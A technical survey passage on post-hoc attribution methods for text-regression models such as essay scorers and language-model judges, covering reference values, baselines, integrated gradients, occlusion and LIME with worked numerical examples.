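# Explaining text-regression models after training: attribution methods, their reliability, and their effect on users' trust and decisions

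## Text regressors and what it means to explain a predicted number

A text regressor is a machine-learning model that takes a text and returns a number on a continuous or ordered scale. An automated essay scorer, for example, might give a student's essay 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Translation companies use text regressors to estimate the quality of a machine translation before a person checks it. A property website can use one to predict the price of a flat from its written description. Chatbot developers train reward models to score candidate answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

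A text regressor predicts a number without giving reasons for it. A student whose essay is scored this way may want to know which passages lost her marks, and a teacher may suspect that the model rewards length and ignores argument. Most current text regressors are neural networks with many millions of parameters, and nobody can find the reasons by reading them. Researchers have therefore developed post-hoc explanation methods, which explain a trained model's predictions without changing the model. The most common kind of explanation for text is an attribution, which gives each word a number for its share in one prediction. Most of these methods were developed around classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, still called their interpretation for regression less well established.

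### From tokens to a score

Manabe and Hagiwara (2021) present *EXPATS*, a toolkit for building text scorers, and describe all such models with one formula, y = f(x, c), where x is the text, c is an optional context such as the essay question, and y is a real number or a level on an ordered scale. Their essay scorer is a typical example.

The software first cuts the essay into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and puts a special marker in front of them. For each token it looks up an embedding, the vector of several hundred numbers by which the model represents that token. An encoder then transforms these vectors layer by layer. (Manabe and Hagiwara used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.) Each layer mixes information between positions, so "sound" in "a sound argument" ends up with a different vector from "sound" in "a loud sound". At the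 end the scorer takes the vector h at the position of the opening marker and turns it into a single number with a linear layer:

f(x) = w · h(x) + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and also adjusts the encoder. It minimises the mean squared error, the average of (f(x) − y)² over essays with known human grades y. Manabe and Hagiwara used 80 percent of the 12,978 essays in ASAP, a public collection from a competition, and trained a separate model for each essay question. Other models differ mostly in the last step, where some average the vectors of all tokens instead of using the vector at one position.

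Squared error treats grades as quantities, so predicting 2 for an essay worth 5 produces nine times the loss of predicting 4, whereas a plain classifier with five grade categories would count each as one mistake. The linear layer's output also has no upper or lower limit, so it can return 5.3 on a five-point scale, and schools that need whole grades round the result afterwards. Explanations normally address the number before rounding, because rounding hides every influence too small to change the grade.

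### When the model writes its score as text

A large language model can grade an essay without any such output layer. Given the essay and a marking scheme, it writes "4". The simplest procedure, as *RELISH* (2026) describes it, is to let the model generate the digits like any other text and convert the string into a number. This is awkward for attribution methods because they work on a scalar, a single number that changes with the input, while a written "4" stays the same under most small changes to the input and then jumps to another value.

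There is a better scalar one step earlier. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, used the probabilities of the score tokens and took their weighted mean:

S(x) = Σ p(s) · s

where s runs over the permitted scores and the probabilities p(s) add up to 1. If a model gives probability 0.1 to a score of 3, 0.6 to 4 and 0.3 to 5, the expected score is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. Liu and colleagues had practical reasons for this. On a scale from 1 to 5 one digit, often 3, tended to dominate, and the models wrote whole numbers even when the prompt requested decimals, so many texts of different quality tied. In their illustration a news summary gets 2.59 for coherence. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) applies the same formula to essays by language learners, on levels from 0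 to 9.

The formula also has a theoretical justification. If success is measured by squared error, the best single number to report from a probability distribution is its mean, a standard result that *TRACT* (2025) restates for language-model judges. Some developers also train on the expected score. *REAL* (2026) describes fine-tuning that directly minimises its squared error, which makes the language model a text regressor in all but its output layer. The mean also does better in practice. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared it with the most likely score across four judge models and two benchmarks of human preference, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Those judges are now old models (GPT-4o was the strongest), but the argument from squared error does not depend on the model.

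Explaining the expected score can give credit to text that doesn't change the most likely score. Suppose that, in the example above, deleting a sentence changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The expected score drops from 4.2 to 4.0, but the most likely score is still 4, so an explanation of the written score would give the sentence no credit. Explaining the probability of the token "4", as one would for a classifier, changes the question. An improvement that moves probability from 4 to 5 makes "4" less likely, so it would show up as evidence against the grade.

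Some companies do not release token probabilities, so Liu and colleagues estimated GPT-4's by sampling 20 scores for each text. With the distribution above, a mean of 20 samples has a standard error of about 0.13, and a difference between two such means has one of about 0.19, so sampling noise would hide the effect of the deleted sentence. Wang and colleagues found that when the model writes a rationale before the score, the distribution narrows and its mean comes close to the most likely score. The essay's words can also affect the score by changing the rationale, and holding the rationale fixed while varying the words misses that effect.

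### Terms

A post-hoc explanation is local if it covers a single prediction and global if it describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Attributions start out local, though researchers often average them over many texts.

Gradient-based methods measure how fast the output changes as the numbers in each token's embedding change, which requires access to the model's internals. Black-box methods only require the ability to run the model. The researcher deletes or replaces words and records how the score changes. Both approaches usually need a baseline, an input that represents the absence of content. The baseline may be an empty text, a row of blanks or, for gradient-based methods, a set of embeddings that doesn't correspond to any text.

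An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model computed, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful, because people judge it by what they would have done themselves. Higgs and colleagues note that an explanation can match a scientist's prior understanding and still misdescribe the model. Manabe and Hagiwara looked at gradient-based highlights for their essay scorer and found that a misspelling such as "ting" stood out in a low-scoring essay, while rare words such as "predators" tended to stand out in high-scoring ones. They took this as a sign that the model was making reasonable decisions. They may be right, but highlights that fall where a teacher might look are evidence of plausibility. Correcting the misspelling and seeing the score rise, for example, would be evidence of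 faithfulness.

Trust is a user's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the extent to which the user's behaviour follows the system's output. A teacher may distrust an automated essay scorer but still copy its grades because she has forty essays to mark. Her reliance is appropriate if she follows the scorer when that improves the grade and overrules it otherwise.

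### What changes when the output is a quantity

Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) give the fullest treatment of explanation for regression in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*. They advise practitioners against applying methods built for classifiers to regression unchanged, and they give two reasons. Their examples are faces, molecules and small data tables, but the argument also applies to text because it concerns the model's output.

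Their first reason is units. A classifier's internal score for "spam" has no natural unit, so people mostly use attributions of it as a picture of which inputs mattered more. A regressor predicts euros, years or grade points, and an attribution can be in the same unit. Take a linear model that adds 3,000 euros to the price of a flat for every square metre. The model's sensitivity to floor area is 3,000 euros per square metre, the same for every flat. An attribution multiplies that weight by the distance from a baseline:

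R_i = w_i · (x_i − x̃_i)

where x_i is the value of feature i and x̃_i its value at the baseline. For a flat of 80 square metres and a baseline of 60, floor area receives 60,000 euros. That is a statement about this flat in money, and a buyer could argue with it.

A statement like "60,000 euros for floor area" can be read as an amount in euros only if the attributions sum to the prediction minus the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness, or conservation by Letzgus and colleagues. A complete explanation can still be wrong because, as Letzgus and colleagues point out, anyone can multiply arbitrary scores by a constant to get the correct total.

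The sign of an attribution also means something different for a regressor than for a classifier, where a positive attribution is evidence for the class. For a regressor, a positive attribution means that the feature raises the predicted number and a negative one that it lowers it, and neither direction is better in itself. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, notes that removing an important feature can move a regressor's prediction either way, so tests of explanations should look at the size of the change.

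How informative an attribution's unit is depends on the scale. Amounts in euros can be added meaningfully. It is less clear that grade points can, since the step from 2 to 3 on a marking scheme may not represent the same gain in quality as the step from 4 to 5, and an attribution of 0.4 grade points is ambiguous for the same reason. Reward scores are even harder to interpret because their zero is arbitrary.

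The second reason is that a predicted number, unlike a classifier's output, has no built-in point of comparison. Explanations of this kind contrast a prediction with some other output. For a classifier, the contrast is with the decision boundary, where the verdict changes from "cat" to "not cat". For a regression model, *XpertAI* (Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, 2024) notes that "Why is the output above 0?" and "Why is the output above 50?" are both reasonable questions. The model doesn't determine which one the user means, so the user has to supply a reference value to compare the prediction with. Many standard methods implicitly use zero.

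Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues show what hangs on this with an auction. Two bidders want an item, one at a price of 1100 and the other at 900, and the item goes for the higher bid:

f = max(1100, 900) = 1100

Against a reference of 0, the two bidders share the credit roughly equally, though the exact split depends on the method. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each bidder's contribution over the possible orders of arrival. If the high bidder arrives first, she raises the price from 0 to 1100 and the low bidder adds nothing. If the low bidder arrives first, he raises it to 900 and she adds 200. The averages are 650 for her and 450 for him.

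Now suppose the seller has a base price of 1000, below which the item stays unsold, and wants to know why the price is 1100 and not 1000. There are only 100 units to distribute, and all of them go to the high bidder, since the low bidder would not have bought the item even at the base price. The low bidder's share falls from 450 to zero, although the bids, the model and the prediction are unchanged.

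Letzgus and colleagues argue against avoiding the problem by turning the regression into a classification, such as "is the price above 1000?", and explaining that, because many functions share the same boundary. For example, the price P and P²/1000 both cross 1000 at the same point, but when P is 1100, the first is 100 above the boundary and the second is 210 above it. The sizes of the attributions would then depend on how the classifier happens to represent its evidence.

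### One reference value, many baselines

A reference value is an output. Attribution methods mostly take a baseline, which is an input, and getting from one to the other is harder than it looks. Letzgus and colleagues begin by writing down the function that the user wants to explain,

g(x) = f(x) − ỹ

with ỹ for the reference value. By itself this subtraction achieves nothing. A complete attribution distributes g(x) − g(x̃), where x̃ is the baseline, and the constant ỹ cancels out. In the auction, with two bids of zero as the baseline, that gives (1100 − 1000) − (0 − 1000) = 1100, and the bidders get 650 and 450 as before.

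To distribute only the 100 units of interest, one needs a baseline at which the model's output is 1000, and many baselines meet that condition. If the baseline bids are 1000 and 900, the high bidder gets 100 and the low bidder 0, as the seller would expect. Baseline bids of 0 and 1000 also produce a price of 1000, but the same averaging over orders then gives the high bidder 150 and the low bidder −50, because the low bidder's real bid of 900 replaces a baseline bid of 1000 and so counts as having lowered the price. Both explanations are complete, and both contrast 1100 with 1000.

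The choice of comparison group can change an explanation outside toy examples too. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) explains simulated loan refusals by contrasting each refused applicant with applicants who passed. Narrowing the comparison group from passing applicants in a given score band to those in the band whom the model treated most like the refused applicant changed the leading reason for 32 percent of applicants. The data were tabular, with a modest number of individually meaningful features. A text can arrive at a given score in far more ways, and there is no obvious reason to expect explanations of text models to be less sensitive to the comparison group.

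One response is to average the explanation over many baselines that all produce the reference value. Letzgus and colleagues say that this reduces the risk of a misleading choice without removing it, at a considerable cost in computing time. Their other proposal is to clip the function:

g⁺(x) = max(0, f(x) − ỹ)

Any output below the reference value now counts as zero. Two bids of zero give a clipped output of 0, so they can remain the baseline, and there is no need to construct a set of bids worth exactly 1000. The high bidder contributes 100 whether she arrives first or second, because the low bid of 900 is below the reference value. She is therefore credited with 100 and the low bidder with 0.

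Clipping works only when the reference value lies between the output at the baseline and the prediction. It can also distort the explanation because it erases all differences below the threshold, though Letzgus and colleagues judge this the lesser bias. *XpertAI* generalizes the method by cutting the output range into bands, clipping the prediction to each band, and letting the user request an explanation of any weighted combination of them. For a model of wine ratings, price was the most important feature in telling an excellent wine from a bad one, but other features linked to quality became much more important when the contrast was with a decent wine. For a model that estimates age from photographs, the attribution for the mouth area changed sign for the oldest faces when the contrast was a nearby age. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon tested that reversal by covering the mouths with an average,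 younger face. The predicted age rose in many cases, so the explanation with the closer reference was the more faithful one, at least in this test.

An alternative that takes less computation is to compute a single explanation against zero and shrink all its numbers in proportion until they add up to the smaller difference. Letzgus and colleagues tested this on five small tabular problems, measuring error against Shapley values of the clipped function. Retraining the network around the new reference value gave errors 17 percent lower than shrinking, and rewriting its last layers gave errors more than 22 percent lower. Because the clipped function has clipping built in, these results show only closeness to one reasonable answer. Both retraining and rewriting run into problems with text. Rewriting requires a layer that sets negative values to zero, followed by a final linear layer, and the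 BERT essay scorer has no such layer before its output. Retraining produces a second model, which may lack the first model's faults, so explaining it may not reveal them.

### An essay scored 4.2

In this made-up example, a scorer gives an essay 4.2 and an empty page 1.0, and the class mean is 3.5. To keep the arithmetic short, we attribute the score to the two halves of the essay. The scorer gives the first half alone 3.3 and the second half alone 2.6. The averaging is the same as in the auction.

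| Contrast | First half | Second half | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty page (1.0) | +1.95 | +1.25 | 3.2 |
| Class mean (3.5), clipped, starting from an empty page | +0.35 | +0.35 | 0.7 |
| A classmate's essay that scores 3.5 | +0.80 | −0.10 | 0.7 |

Both halves get a lot of credit when the reference is an empty page, as would almost any page of competent English. Much of the 3.2 points is for having written an essay at all, which the student already knew. Letzgus and colleagues saw the same effect in a model that predicts age from faces. For a 96-year-old, every facial feature counted as evidence when the reference was 10 years, but when it was 80, the evidence came mainly from the area around the eyes.

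The class mean is closer to what a student would ask about. With clipping, the two halves split the 0.7 evenly, because the essay needs both to get past 3.5. This split correctly describes the clipped function, but clipping distorts the comparison between the halves, since losing the first would lower the score by 1.6 points and losing the second by only 0.9.

The last row replaces the empty page with a classmate's essay of average quality, which scores 3.5. The scorer gives 4.3 to the student's first half joined to the classmate's second half, and 3.4 to the reverse combination. The student's second half now has a slightly negative contribution because the classmate's is better. No single essay represents the class mean, and another classmate's essay with the same 3.5 but a weak ending would make that contribution positive.

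Text is harder to compare with a baseline than bids or floor areas, because the words of two texts don't line up. The area of one flat can be compared with the area of another, but the fortieth word of one essay has no counterpart in another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, suggests a paraphrase as one possible reference for a sentence, but even a paraphrase rarely matches the original token for token. Researchers therefore have to pad, trim or align the baseline before running the method, which can change the baseline's score. *XU-RS* (2026) measured this effect for a language model, using a single number for the model's uncertainty as the output to be explained. In one pair, the prompt scored 0.479 below its reference as originally written, but 0.003 above the reference after alignment. The attributions summed almost exactly to 0.003, so they would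 have passed a completeness check even though they did not explain the original difference. Researchers can catch this with little extra compute by running the model on the baseline in the exact form the method receives and reporting that score next to the attributions.

Clipping fails for students who score below the class mean, and they are also the most likely to want an explanation. For example, another essay in the same class scores 3.1, and the baseline, an empty page, scores 1.0. Both scores are below the reference value of 3.5, so the clipped function is zero all the way from the baseline to the essay, and every word gets an attribution of zero. Explaining why this essay fell short of the mean requires a baseline text that scores at least 3.5, and someone has to decide whose text to use.

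## Gradient-based attribution: saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients

Dividing an essay's score between its two halves takes four runs of the scorer: on an empty page, each half and the whole essay. Applying the same method to 300 separate words would take 2^300 runs. Gradient-based methods avoid this by measuring how fast the score changes as the numbers in each word's embedding change. Software that trains neural networks can compute this for all words in one pass.

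### From a gradient to one number per token

A derivative needs an input that can change by small amounts, and a word can't. Nothing in English lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "great". Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, describe the usual solution in Captum, a library of explanation methods from Meta. The software takes the gradient with respect to the embeddings, after the step that looks them up. For a scorer f and a token i whose embedding e_i has d coordinates, the gradient is a vector of the same length:

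g_i = (∂f/∂e_i1, …, ∂f/∂e_id)

To compute the gradient, the software runs the text through the model, then works backwards from the score, applying the chain rule layer by layer. Training uses the same backward pass to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the pass continues down to the embeddings. This also works for the expected score of a language-model judge, because that score changes smoothly with the token probabilities.

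This leaves several hundred numbers per token, and a reader wants one. A common form of saliency takes the length of the vector, its L2 norm:

saliency_i = √(Σ_j g_ij²)

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Jacobian Scopes* that this length is the largest change in the output, per unit of nudge, that a tiny nudge to the token's embedding could cause. The nudge may go in any direction, so the length is never negative and doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the score.

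Gradient times input multiplies each coordinate of the gradient by the same coordinate of the embedding and adds up the products:

a_i = Σ_j e_ij · g_ij

Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates. "Precise" has the embedding (1, 2) and the gradient (0.3, 0.4), and "muddled" has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (−0.3, −0.4). Both have a saliency of 0.5. Gradient times input gives +1.1 for "precise" and −1.0 for "muddled". (Adding up the raw gradient would also keep a sign, but a rather meaningless one, since it describes what happens when every coordinate rises by the same amount.)

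The sign of an attribution is important for a regressor. BERTAgent, which scores texts for agency (goal orientation), returns about 0.44 for "hard working individual" and −0.57 for "hardly working individual". A saliency map could highlight "hard" and "hardly" equally strongly without showing whether each word raised or lowered the score.

Signed attributions can also be added. The model's tokenizer splits "unmotivated" into three pieces, and Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, summed the three values to get one for the word. They also summed the values within grammatical groups, because in "not lazy" most of the attribution fell on "not".

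They then set to zero every attribution whose sign disagreed with the overall score. In a sentence with positive agency overall, for example, "lazy" received a negative attribution, which they thought might confuse readers. A display built this way for essays would show a student with a good grade only what she did well. In one analysis they also rescaled the remaining values to add up to the score again, so the explanation looked complete even though the contrary evidence had been removed.

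### When the score flattens near the top

Saliency and gradient times input both use the model's slope at a single point, the text as it stands. That causes trouble when the score levels off. Take a scorer with one input x, the amount of evidence of good writing, and a scale that tops out at 6:

f(x) = 6(1 − e^(−x))

At x = 3 the score is 5.70 and the slope is 6e^(−3), or about 0.30. Gradient times input is 3 × 0.30, or about 0.90, so it attributes less than a sixth of the score to x, even though the score depends only on x.

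The slope is correct. A small increase in x would raise the score at a rate of 0.30 per unit. This is useful to a student who wants to know whether more x would help, but it doesn't show what produced the score of 5.70.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give a more extreme case, a function that rises from 0 to 1 and is flat from x = 1 onwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets zero attribution, even though the output would be 0 without it. They argue that any attribution method should satisfy sensitivity, which means that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero attribution.

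A text regressor with a linear output layer has no built-in ceiling, but its encoder may learn to level off because no training essay has a grade above the maximum. The expected score of a language-model judge has to level off. Its derivative with respect to the logit for score s (the raw value that the model turns into a probability) is p(s) · (s − S), where p(s) is the probability of s and S is the expected score. If the judge splits its probability evenly between 4 and 5, the derivative for 5 is 0.25. If it puts 0.99 on 5 and 0.01 on 4, the derivative is about 0.01, so the same small change in the logit moves the score about 1/25 as much. Gradients therefore tend to shrink for every word in the best essays. The ranking of words within one essay can survive this, but comparisons between essays become unreliable.

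### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to fix the problem. The method adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline e′ to the text e:

IG_i = Σ_j (e_ij − e′_ij) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(e′ + α(e − e′))/∂e_ij dα

As α increases from 0 to 1, the model's input moves from the baseline to the actual text, with all the embeddings changing together. For the flattening scorer with a baseline of 0, the result is 3 · ∫₀¹ 6e^(−3α) dα = 6(1 − e^(−3)) = 5.70, which is the whole score.

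With a neural network nobody can solve the integral by hand, so the software takes m equal steps and averages the gradients:

IG_i ≈ Σ_j (e_ij − e′_ij) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂f(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′))/∂e_ij, with k running from 1 to m

With a single step and a baseline of zero, this is just gradient times input, an equivalence that *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out. More steps bring the total closer to the exact answer:

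| Steps | Attribution to x | Shortfall from 5.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 84% |
| 10 | 4.89 | 14% |
| 20 | 5.28 | 7% |
| 50 | 5.53 | 3% |
| 300 | 5.67 | 0.5% |

Researchers can calculate this shortfall for a real model too, because integrated gradients is complete, meaning that the exact attributions add up to f(e) − f(e′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Running the model on e and e′ gives that difference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum against it and adding steps if the sum is off. They found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5 percent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Taking each gradient at the middle of its step instead of the end also reduces the error. In the example, 20 steps then give 5.70.

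Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness especially desirable when people use the model's output as a number, and give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums. But completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, not how they are divided among the inputs. Suppose a grade is the lower of two marks, 1 for content and 3 for language, and both marks are 0 at the baseline. Integrated gradients credits the whole grade of 1 to content, the lower mark, while the Shapley value credits each mark with 0.5. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one over the other.

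### Zero, padding or mask

The baseline for a text usually repeats one stand-in vector at every position in the text. Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros. This isn't a valid input, but they argue that training leaves unimportant words with short vectors, so a zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. Other researchers use the embedding of the padding token, which fills unused positions, or of the mask token, which hides words from BERT during its original training.

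The model's output for such a baseline of stand-in tokens can be anything. Sundararajan and colleagues advise picking a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that the attributions account for the whole prediction, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still includes a near-zero score in its definition of a baseline. That is reasonable when the output is a class probability, but zero isn't a grade on an essay scale from 1 to 5, and it is arbitrary in a reward model. If the essay scorer returns 2.0 for a row of masks, the attributions for an essay scored 4.2 will add up to 2.2. This is fine if the reader knows about the 2.0, but nobody chose it as a reference value, and few people would ask for an essay's score to be explained relative to it.

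The baseline output can also vary with text length. Aghababaei and colleagues measured it on the agency model for four baselines: zeros, padding, mask, and the average of all vocabulary embeddings. With padding or the average embedding, the output peaked for short texts and settled at a high value for long ones. With the mask, it stayed roughly constant. Attributions for a short and a long text can therefore have different starting points, even with the same baseline token. Aghababaei and colleagues chose zeros, which gave the lowest output at almost every length.

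Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, recommends the mask. He argues that the padding embedding is never trained, so it may happen to lie close to some words and far from others, whereas the model has been trained to accept the mask in place of any word. Switching from padding to mask greatly improved integrated gradients on his sentiment classifiers. On the agency model, however, the mask was consistently the worst of the four baselines, though by a small margin. Both studies judged attributions by removing or keeping the top-ranked words and measuring how far the output moved. Because their results conflict, anyone explaining a new scorer should probably try several baselines.

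Many current scorers have no mask token to use as a baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses one for a model trained to fill in masked tokens, and argues that models trained only to predict the next token have no equivalent. These models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. Most reward models and language-model judges are of this second type.

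Real texts can also serve as baselines. *XU-RS* uses Expected Gradients, which averages the calculation over many reference prompts, here other medical exam questions. The attributions then add up to the prediction minus the average output at the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows. This suggests a way to explain essays that score below the class mean, which clipping can't do. If the baselines for the student who scored 3.1 were all her classmates' essays, with a mean score of 3.5, her attributions would add up to −0.4. As before, though, padding or trimming the classmates' essays to the right length can change their scores.

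### Points that correspond to no word

Integrated gradients adds up gradients mostly from points that match no word's embedding and did not occur in training. For example, no word has the embedding halfway between that of "good" and a row of zeros. The completeness check can't detect this problem, because the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, however the model behaves between them.

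Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes close to real words. Their algorithm starts from the word and picks an "anchor" among that word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. The sum requires every coordinate to move in only one direction, so the algorithm adjusts any coordinate of the anchor that doesn't lie between the word and the baseline. The adjusted vector is the next point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor. For one sentiment classifier, this cut the average distance from the path to the nearest real word by about a third.

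Sanyal and Ren tested three models from the BERT family on three sets of film reviews, and discretized integrated gradients beat the other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In one combination, removing the top fifth of the words changed the predicted probability by 0.31, against 0.25 for ordinary integrated gradients. But the careful search for anchors may matter less than these results suggest. In another combination, removing the top words lowered the log-probability of the predicted class by 0.45 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.88 for the best version of the new method, but choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary gave 0.83. The bent path also complicates the completeness check. Adding steps lengthens the path and increases the error in the sum, so Sanyal and Ren insert midpoints between existing points instead, which reduced the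 error from 4.9 to 1.9 percent.

Enguehard is more concerned with the whole sentence than with individual words, because moving every embedding at once may produce intermediate sentences that mean something quite different from the original. Sequential integrated gradients therefore moves one word at a time from the mask to its real embedding and keeps the others fixed. Enguehard tested it on the same nine combinations, now with the mask as baseline. In seven of them, removing the words it ranked highest had more effect than removing those ranked highest by ordinary integrated gradients. On the same test, the discretized method had less effect than ordinary integrated gradients in all nine, so its earlier advantage may have depended on the padding baseline.

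The sequential method does not satisfy completeness overall, because each word's attribution has its own baseline. In one test, the sum of the attributions was off from the model's output difference by 4.82 on average, compared with 0.30 for ordinary integrated gradients. Enguehard also divides the attributions by their overall size, so a regressor's attributions would lose their units.

Enguehard shows that, before that division, a word's attribution summed over its coordinates equals the score of the full text minus the score with that word masked. Two runs of the model give the same number without any gradients. Sequential integrated gradients, summed this way, is therefore equivalent to masking words one at a time but takes more computation, so its good results on tests that remove words are not very surprising.

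### A comparison on a text regressor

Both of those papers used sentiment classifiers. BERTAgent, the agency model in the 2025 comparison, is a regressor. In its source code, the model has a single output, which is returned as the score. Aghababaei and colleagues ran it on tweets, sentences from film reviews, sentences from women's accounts of verbal aggression, and very short posts. They ranked words by the absolute value of their attributions and measured the absolute change in the score after removing the top words or keeping only those.

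Sequential integrated gradients did no better than the ordinary method, except in the removal test on texts of up to ten tokens. One possible reason is that in a longer text other words often carry the same information, so masking one word at a time shows little. The sequential method also took about ten times as long, at 4.66 seconds per short post against 0.45. Two faster methods, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, took about 0.05 seconds but consistently did worst. Aghababaei and colleagues left out the discretized method because of the computation it requires and because Sanyal and Ren found no consistent gain on RoBERTa, the language model underlying the agency scorer. They chose ordinary integrated gradients with zeros as the baseline and 300 steps.

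Three psychologists then judged the resulting highlights on 178 texts. In their judgment, the highlights mostly caught the passages that expressed agency, but about 20 percent of the texts had false alarms, and quality fell as texts got longer and scores got weaker. These judgments measure plausibility, and the psychologists saw the highlights after the clean-up had removed contrary signs.

The paper's last application uses classifiers instead of the agency regressor, even where the data would have allowed regression. Women had rated their shame and fear on scales from 1 to 7, and Aghababaei and colleagues deliberately overfitted seven-category classifiers to 336 stories. The resulting lists of shame and fear words describe those classifiers and that small dataset.

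### Newer language models

Recent tests on larger transformers mostly involve explaining token predictions. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer models while they generate text, compared several gradient methods on language models and vision-language models and found integrated gradients the most reliable. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues returned to the plain gradient norm but used it to explain a property of the whole probability distribution instead of the logit of one token. Across six language models and two datasets, their method beat established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations.

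That gain doesn't carry over to a scorer with a linear output layer, which, unlike a language-model judge, has no output distribution to explain. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues had a model continue a series of numbers, and one of their measures attributed the sharpness of its predicted distribution to the input. The same calculation might show which sentences in an essay make a judge split its probability between 3 and 4, though they did not try it on grades.

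Other variants change the backward pass. RelP, which *Matryoshka attribution* describes, replaces some of the standard rules for computing gradients in a transformer and then applies gradient times input. It has worked well for finding neurons that influence a language model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to earlier methods with modified rules because they can give different attributions to two networks that return the same output for every input. Such an explanation would be hard to defend to a student disputing a grade, because it could change when the developers rewrote the scorer's internals without changing any score.

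## Black-box attribution: occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

A method that uses only a scorer's outputs avoids this problem. If two scorers return the same score for every text, they get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if they work differently inside. Such methods also work on a scorer that a company offers only over the internet, where outsiders can't compute gradients. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) calls these methods model-agnostic because they make no assumptions about the model's internals. The best-known ones differ in which altered versions of the text they give the scorer and in how they turn the scores into one number per word.

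A two-word review is enough to compare them. Suppose a model predicts star ratings with the formula

f = 3 + g − 0.5n − 2gn

where g is 1 if the text contains "good" and 0 if it doesn't, and n does the same for "not". The empty text scores 3, "good" scores 4, "not" scores 2.5 and "not good" scores 1.5. The last term is an interaction, an effect of −2 that the two words have only together. "Not good" scores 1.5 stars less than the empty text, and an attribution method has to divide that difference between the two words.

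### Occlusion

Occlusion deletes or masks one word at a time and records the change:

o_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

A 350-word essay takes 351 runs of the scorer. In the example, deleting only "good" raises the rating from 1.5 to 2.5, so "good" gets −1. Deleting only "not" raises it from 1.5 to 4, so "not" gets −2.5.

Both numbers correctly predict the effect of an edit, but they add up to −3.5, while the model's prediction for the whole text is only 1.5 below its prediction for the empty text. Occlusion counts the −2 interaction twice because each deletion removes it.

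The sum can also be too small. For the essay that scored 4.2, removing the first half lowers the score by 1.6 points and removing the second half lowers it by 0.9. These drops add up to 2.5, but the essay scores 3.2 points more than an empty page. In an extreme case, a model adds a star if a review contains "superb" or "excellent", and a review contains both. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the prediction, so both words get zero.

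Sequential integrated gradients amounts to occlusion with a mask, so its weak results on the agency regressor probably apply to occlusion too.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) for "any classifier or regressor". LIME deletes many words at once, in many random combinations, and fits a linear model, called the surrogate, to the resulting scores. The surrogate's coefficients are the attributions.

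Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does. It counts the different words in the text, d of them. It draws a number between 1 and d, with every number equally likely, and deletes that many randomly chosen words wherever they occur. It does this 5,000 times by default, so the average version has lost about half its vocabulary. The scorer then rates every version, and each version k gets a weight for its closeness to the original:

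π_k = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t_k))² / 2ν²)

where t_k is the share of different words deleted and ν is the bandwidth, 0.25 by default. Finally, the software chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ_k π_k · (f(x_k) − β_0 − Σ_i β_i z_ki)²

plus a small penalty on large coefficients. Here z_ki is 1 if word i is present in version k and 0 if not.

With LIME's default bandwidth, a version of the text missing a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing nine tenths gets 0.02. Every number of deletions is equally likely, so versions that have lost more than 30 percent of their words still carry about 44 percent of the total weight. The resulting explanation is therefore only loosely local.

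The Python library LIME has a regression mode for data tables but none for text. According to the documentation, users of the text explainer must supply a function that takes a list of texts and returns a table of class probabilities, with one column per class. But the fit doesn't need probabilities. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that LIME always fits a real-valued function, which for a classifier is the probability of a class. Users with a text regressor can therefore return the scores as a table with a single column. The software numbers columns from 0 but explains column 1 by default, so they also have to request column 0 with labels=(0,). The coefficients are then in the units of the score, such as stars or grade points. Users should switch off the bar chart of class probabilities in the library's web display, because the scores aren't probabilities.

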